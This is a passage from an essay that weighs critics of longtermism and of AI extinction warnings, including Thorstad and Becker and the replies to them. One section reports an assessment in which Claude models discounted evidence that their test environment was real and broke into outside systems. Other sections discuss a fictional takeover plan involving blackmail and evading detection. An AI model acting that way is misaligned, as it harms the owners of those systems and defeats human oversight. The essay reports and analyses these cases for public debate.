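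The commenter acknowledged that both settlements could be lost without dying out in the same year. If one fails and the other needs 50 years to replace it, the survivor might fail in the meantime. That raises the annual risk of losing both to about 1 in 100 million, which is ten times too high. A third settlement would bring the risk far below one in a billion again.

Shared dangers are harder to deal with. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of a war that would destroy every settlement. With two settlements, the total annual risk is one in a million plus 1 in 10 billion. With ten, the second number becomes negligible, but the total can never fall below one in a million, however many settlements there are. Humanity could then expect to last about a million years. To expect to last a billion years, it would need the risk from all shared causes to be no more than one in a billion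 a year. Thorstad could then ask how anybody knows the risk will be that low.

The commenter considered two shared causes apart from war. One is false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If people could trigger it, the commenter said, Thorstad would be right. The other is a hostile AI, but the commenter thought that within a few centuries it would either have destroyed humanity or become very unlikely to. That holds if people have to solve AI safety only once. In the discussion of *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo asks whether a safe AI would end the danger or only give people some time before they built its successor. If every new system brought a fresh risk, the floor could stay above one in a billion indefinitely.

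Distance between settlements might lower the minimum level of risk, even if adding more settlements alone would not. Mathers pointed out that the speed of light makes it difficult for any danger to reach every settlement at once, and that a war between stars would take years to begin. Distance would not help against a danger that the settlers took with them, such as a hidden fault in an AI they all used. Mathers gave at least a 25 per cent chance that existential risk would fall below 1 in 100,000 per century after people had settled around 60 star systems. That level is still a hundred times Thorstad's threshold, though Mathers expected the risk to be much lower with a thousand systems. He also wondered whether people would bother to settle other stars if nobody on Earth gained anything from it.

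In May 2025 he asked on the EA Forum, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), whether leading longtermists had ever properly answered Thorstad. The replies discuss Thorstad's work, not Becker's book. One user, Trammell, said that earlier writers had refuted all of Thorstad's important arguments before he made them. His example was asteroid monitoring, which he said does more than twice as much long-term good per dollar as the best global health charity does in the short term. Karthik Tadepalli objected that longtermists mostly give their money to other things, especially AI safety, where predictions are much less reliable. Trammell said he was not defending work on AI. His example may support longtermism as a theory, but it doesn't help Ord show that AI deserves more attention than the climate.

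In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) called Thorstad a thoughtful critic but rejected his conclusions. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Mathers, made perhaps the most useful point for longtermists, that they need only a chance of a very large future that isn't vanishingly small. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will disappear after this century, then removing this century's one-in-six risk is still worth more than 16,000 centuries in expectation. Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is extremely improbable, not just implausible.

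But this all depends on the 1 per cent figure. If the right figure is one in a billion, the possibility of lasting safety adds about two months to the value of the same achievement, and the ordinary reasons for wanting to survive the century matter far more. Becker's complaint about tiny probabilities applies to this number as much as to any other. Mathers thinks Thorstad sometimes pushes his points too far, but was sympathetic to his broader conclusion. He wrote that if critics keep finding ways the estimates could be wildly wrong, at some point people should stop trusting those estimates.

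## The dispute over AI risk and Becker's later statements

Becker rejects Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 existential risk from AI mainly because he thinks nobody is close to building a superintelligence. This claim is more factual than philosophical, and the facts have changed a good deal since he made it.

### Becker's case against superintelligence

Becker also applies his argument about exponential trends to AI forecasts, saying that Moore's law is slowing and so nobody can count on it to deliver a superintelligence. He also thinks his subjects misunderstand intelligence. According to Wood's summary of this part of the book, Becker says they treat it as a single quantity, like the "g" that psychologists use for general intelligence, and expect to reproduce it by copying the human brain. Becker answers that scientists are a long way from understanding the brain, partly because single neurons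 seem to do much computing on their own.

In his interview with Riley, Becker recalled a dinner at which people working on AI discussed how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, though none of them had a definition of it. He also mentioned Peter Thiel's idea of forcing physicists to work on AI or longevity, and said that a world-class string theorist would not necessarily be any good at longevity research, even after retraining. If ability is that specialised, a machine that beats people at one task may be useless at another. But Becker said he did not think the attempt to build AI was foolish, and that it was worth finding out what kind of machine, if any, could do everything people do.

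The missing definition is also one of Melanie Mitchell's complaints about surveys of AI risk. If one researcher takes AGI to mean a program that can pass for a person in conversation, and another takes it to mean a machine that can run a company, the average of their predicted dates means very little. She also complains that the samples are unrepresentative, which is just as serious. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and 30 per cent of the worried ones answer a questionnaire but only 10 per cent of the others do. The worried researchers would then make up a quarter of the replies, though they are a tenth of the field. These are good reasons to distrust the surveys, but they don't show that the risk is small.

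According to The Atlantic's *Publishing's New Microgenre*, Becker complains in his Atlantic review that the optimistic "accelerationists" and the "doomers" both exaggerate distant possibilities and overlook the harm that careless use of AI can do now. The review's title calls the doomers "useful idiots", meaning people whose sincere campaigning serves someone else's purposes.

### Wood's reply

Wood wrote the only detailed reply to these arguments that is addressed to Becker. He says the point about copying the brain is out of date because developers now train large neural networks, whose abilities emerge during training without anyone specifying them. He argues that an AI could be dangerous if it were good enough at observing, predicting, planning and learning from the results, whatever was going on inside it.

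He makes fun of the argument about "g" by imagining chimpanzees who notice that no single number measures all the ways humans outperform them, and who conclude that they will stay in charge of their own future. The joke is fair, since chimpanzees lost control of their forests without anybody defining intelligence. Becker's demand for a definition is therefore a poor objection to the claim that AI is dangerous, though it is a good objection to a forecast of AGI in 2030, because the forecast means nothing without a definition.

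Wood says that superintelligence doesn't depend on smooth exponential growth. In his view, progress only has to continue until AI systems can improve the design of their successors. He lists several ways it could continue, including specialised chips, artificial training data and new kinds of network. This answers the claim that a slowdown in Moore's law makes superintelligence "imaginary", but it doesn't show that the remaining improvements would be enough.

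Wood also accuses Becker of treating uncertainty as a reason not to worry. He says that when AI safety advocates decline to give a precise probability of disaster, Becker behaves as if they had admitted there was no danger. Wood compares this to climate change denial. The comparison is not exact, because scientists can measure warming and are mainly unsure how bad it will get, while nobody knows whether a superintelligence will exist. But someone who is unsure still has to decide how much to worry. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million expected deaths. That figure includes only people alive today, so Becker's objections to longtermism don't affect it.

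Becker came close to raising the doomers' fear when he talked to Riley. He asked why a data centre full of Einsteins would work for the company that owned it. The company could threaten to turn them off, he said, but then it would be keeping slaves. Becker meant this as a moral criticism of people who look forward to such a data centre, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what would happen if the threat didn't work.

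### Answers to other reviewers

There is no record of a reply to the Atlantic review from MIRI or a writer on LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger close to the rationalist community, answered many other critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but did not mention Becker. Some of his answers would also apply to Becker.

In *More Was Possible*, her Asterisk review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier asked why the book did not spend more time showing that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was likely. Mowshowitz replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book makes a conditional claim about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, and acknowledges that this may not happen soon. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, accepts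 the conditional claim but doubts that superintelligence is imminent.

By this standard, most of Becker's case does not contradict the book's title, because he argues that nobody will build superintelligence soon. He could accept the title and still think the book unimportant, just as someone can accept that a large enough asteroid would kill everyone without expecting one soon. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to stop AI development, which would mean giving up a great deal. To justify that, they need to show that superintelligence is likely enough, and pointing out that their claim is conditional does not show this.

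Mowshowitz's second answer was to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had pointed out that existing AIs show no malice. Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't depend on malice. People who flood a valley to make a reservoir rarely hate the animals that live there. On his account, a powerful enough AI pursuing almost any goal would rearrange the world in ways that left no room for humans. This partly answers Becker, who according to Wood expects an AI capable of examining its own thoughts to be kinder. A lack of hatred would not be enough to protect people, and self-knowledge doesn't obviously produce concern for others. Becker could still ask why anyone should expect systems that nobody has built yet to pursue a goal so single-mindedly.

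Collier had also argued that AI has progressed continuously, which counts against a sudden explosion. Mowshowitz replied that continuous progress can still lead to an explosion later, and added, "Extend curves." That is a reasonable reply to Collier, but it works badly against Becker, who objects that people extend curves that are bound to flatten. Wood's argument that the curve need only reach a certain height is a better reply to him. Gradual progress should also make people less confident of doom, because it would give developers more chances to learn from mistakes. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a LessWrong reply to Collier's review, wrote that without a sharp break in progress the case for doom is "maybe plausible" but not certain.

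Mowshowitz agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, and would add "probably" to their title. He thinks a 98 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone is too high, but "a lot less absurd than 2%".

Mowshowitz's first round-up also quotes a response to the complaint about definitions. When the New York Times said that the book failed to define its terms, Steven Adler replied that it defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. The book does include definitions, though a critic may still find them inadequate.

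### What Becker has said since

That complaint came up again in October 2025, when Becker recorded a video conversation about the book with Dave Karpf. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, his written highlights of the conversation, Karpf says that the authors cannot define intelligence and "just sort of handwave it away". He does not mention the definitions Adler had pointed to. Becker's own remarks, as Karpf reports them, were mostly about Yudkowsky's style and character. He said the book read like the work of a precocious teenager who had never grown out of his worst habits, and he imagined a better world in which Yudkowsky had become a middling science fiction writer.

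Becker had not softened his criticism by April 2026. In *More, Everything, Forever With Adam Becker* (2026), an episode of the technology critic Ed Zitron's podcast Better Offline, he described the rationalists as one of several "AI cults" and called their story of an AI that rewrites its own code and ends humanity "a sci-fi fantasy". He also said the industry was in a bubble. He granted that AI was changing how people write software, but said programmers tend to regard their own work as the highest human achievement and so assume that a machine that can do it can do anything.

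He was also dismissive of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had presented as alarmingly good at finding security flaws. Becker was willing to believe that it helped find certain kinds, but called the April announcement a "marketing gimmick". The model's ability was real, though the announcement may well have been good marketing too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that the model found in 60 hours while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication.

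Becker's main concern is still the harm AI does now. In an interview with Keen On America, he called current systems "solutions in search of a problem" and said their ecological footprint might outweigh their benefits. On Better Offline, he complained that companies like to talk about machines powerful enough to destroy the world but not about people who are "going insane and dying" because of existing products.

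He has also started a podcast, *Dreaming Against the Machine*, about what a good future might look like. This partly addresses the complaint by Wood and Del Río Rodríguez that he offers no alternative. When Zitron asked for examples, Becker suggested taking power away from technology billionaires and doing without space colonies and superintelligent AI, but said he was still working out the rest. The guests he announced included the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, Zitron, Karpf and critics of biased algorithms, but none of the people his book criticises. There is no record of him answering Wood, Del Río Rodríguez or any other critic from these communities.

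### Is superhuman AI near?

It has arrived in some fields. In November 2026 mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Both came with versions that a computer can check line by line, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

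These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI is mostly hype. They also weaken Becker's remark about programmers, since successors to the systems that wrote code have now done some of the hardest intellectual work. But mathematics resembles programming in that a computer can often check whether an answer is right, which makes it easy to train a system by letting it try many times and rewarding success. Nobody can check a foreign policy or a business plan that way, so Becker may still be right that ability is specialised.

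Outside forecasters expected broader abilities to take much longer. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) said 2047. The question avoids one of Mitchell's objections because it specifies what the AI would have to do. Her worry about samples still applies, as it does to any panel that people have to agree to join.

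The forecasters answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, and some of them might now give earlier dates. But even 2050 does little to support Becker, because it is only 24 years away, within the expected lifetime of most people now alive. The milestone is also demanding. An AI that could do most AI research but was a mediocre lawyer would not meet it, yet might already have reached Wood's tipping point, at which AI improves AI. Becker can no longer call the idea imaginary with much confidence, though he can fairly say that the date is unknown.

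### Can AI systems escape human control?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models found evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless and misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

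The incidents fit Mowshowitz's argument that an AI can do damage without malice, and they show that a company's safeguards can fail through an ordinary mistake. They fit at least as well with Becker's argument that the danger lies in careless use of existing systems. They provide almost no evidence about extinction. Nothing in the assessment suggests that the models were trying to harm people or gain power for themselves, and a system that breaks into a company's computers is still very far from being able to survive without humans, let alone kill them all.

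Marcus thinks that the rest of the path to extinction is a chain of improbable steps. In the book's fictional scenario, the AI has to make a biological weapon, blackmail people and avoid detection, among other things. If five steps each have an even chance of success, the whole plan works about 3 per cent of the time. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story tries many plans and keeps others in reserve. With ten independent plans, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is about 27 per cent. But the plans might not be independent. If they all require the AI to run its own power stations, and it can't, they all fail.

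A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post made an objection of this kind. A superintelligence's chips wear out, and replacing them takes a worldwide supply chain and the knowledge of tens of millions of people. An AI that killed those people would soon stop working, so it would do better to keep them "onside". The reader still thought that humans might lose control, which, if permanent, would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. The objection is strong for the next few years but depends on robots remaining unable to do those people's work. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also treats the argument for extinction as incomplete. The incidents of 2026 have not filled the gaps.

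### Do the warnings help the companies?

Becker's phrase "useful idiots" implies that they do. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the extinction story one that the AI industry has imposed on the public. The usual reply is that the people giving the warnings mean them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes a note in which he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." This is relevant to Ball's claim but not to Becker's, because the phrase "useful idiots" implies sincerity and Becker already accepts that Yudkowsky is sincere.

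There is good evidence that the warnings helped the companies get started. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with influencing the decision to found OpenAI, and Altman has said that Yudkowsky probably deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. Transformer's reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who shares Yudkowsky's worries, writes that his warnings about AI's power proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

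The communities still have links to the companies, but these don't always encourage talk of doom. Zach Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company. When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, he publicly attacked it as overconfident and said it distracted people from other risks. Mowshowitz thought the attack was unbecoming of a trustee. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira that safety advocates who join the companies are selling out. She also criticised Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz. If she is right, the companies gain more from the advocates' labour and reputation than from their warnings.

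By late 2026 some of the warnings were unwelcome to the companies. In October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged staff who care about safety to resign. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web (November 2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, noted that the statement came just before Anthropic's planned public share sale. Altman had signed the centre's 2023 statement on extinction.

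It would be odd for a company to want to scare off its investors or its most talented employees. The computer scientist Cal Newport had already argued in May, in the Deep Questions with Cal Newport episode *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (2026), that warnings of doom from the companies' leaders looked bad for business, and that the leaders were backing away from them as share sales approached and public opinion soured. Becker's charge is therefore a better fit for the years when the companies were raising money and recruiting than for 2026. It also applies better to a chief executive who announces a frightening product and then sells it than to Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build it.

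The warnings could still help the companies by drawing attention away from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues this about data centres and military AI. Mowshowitz had dismissed the same idea when Robinson raised it, saying that preventing extinction did not conflict with dealing with other risks. His reply overlooks the limited time that legislators and newspapers have. But the two causes can also support each other. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely treats extinction and mass unemployment as real dangers and argues that managing them will mean taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry. Becker also wants to take on that power, and he could do so without first settling whether superintelligence is possible.
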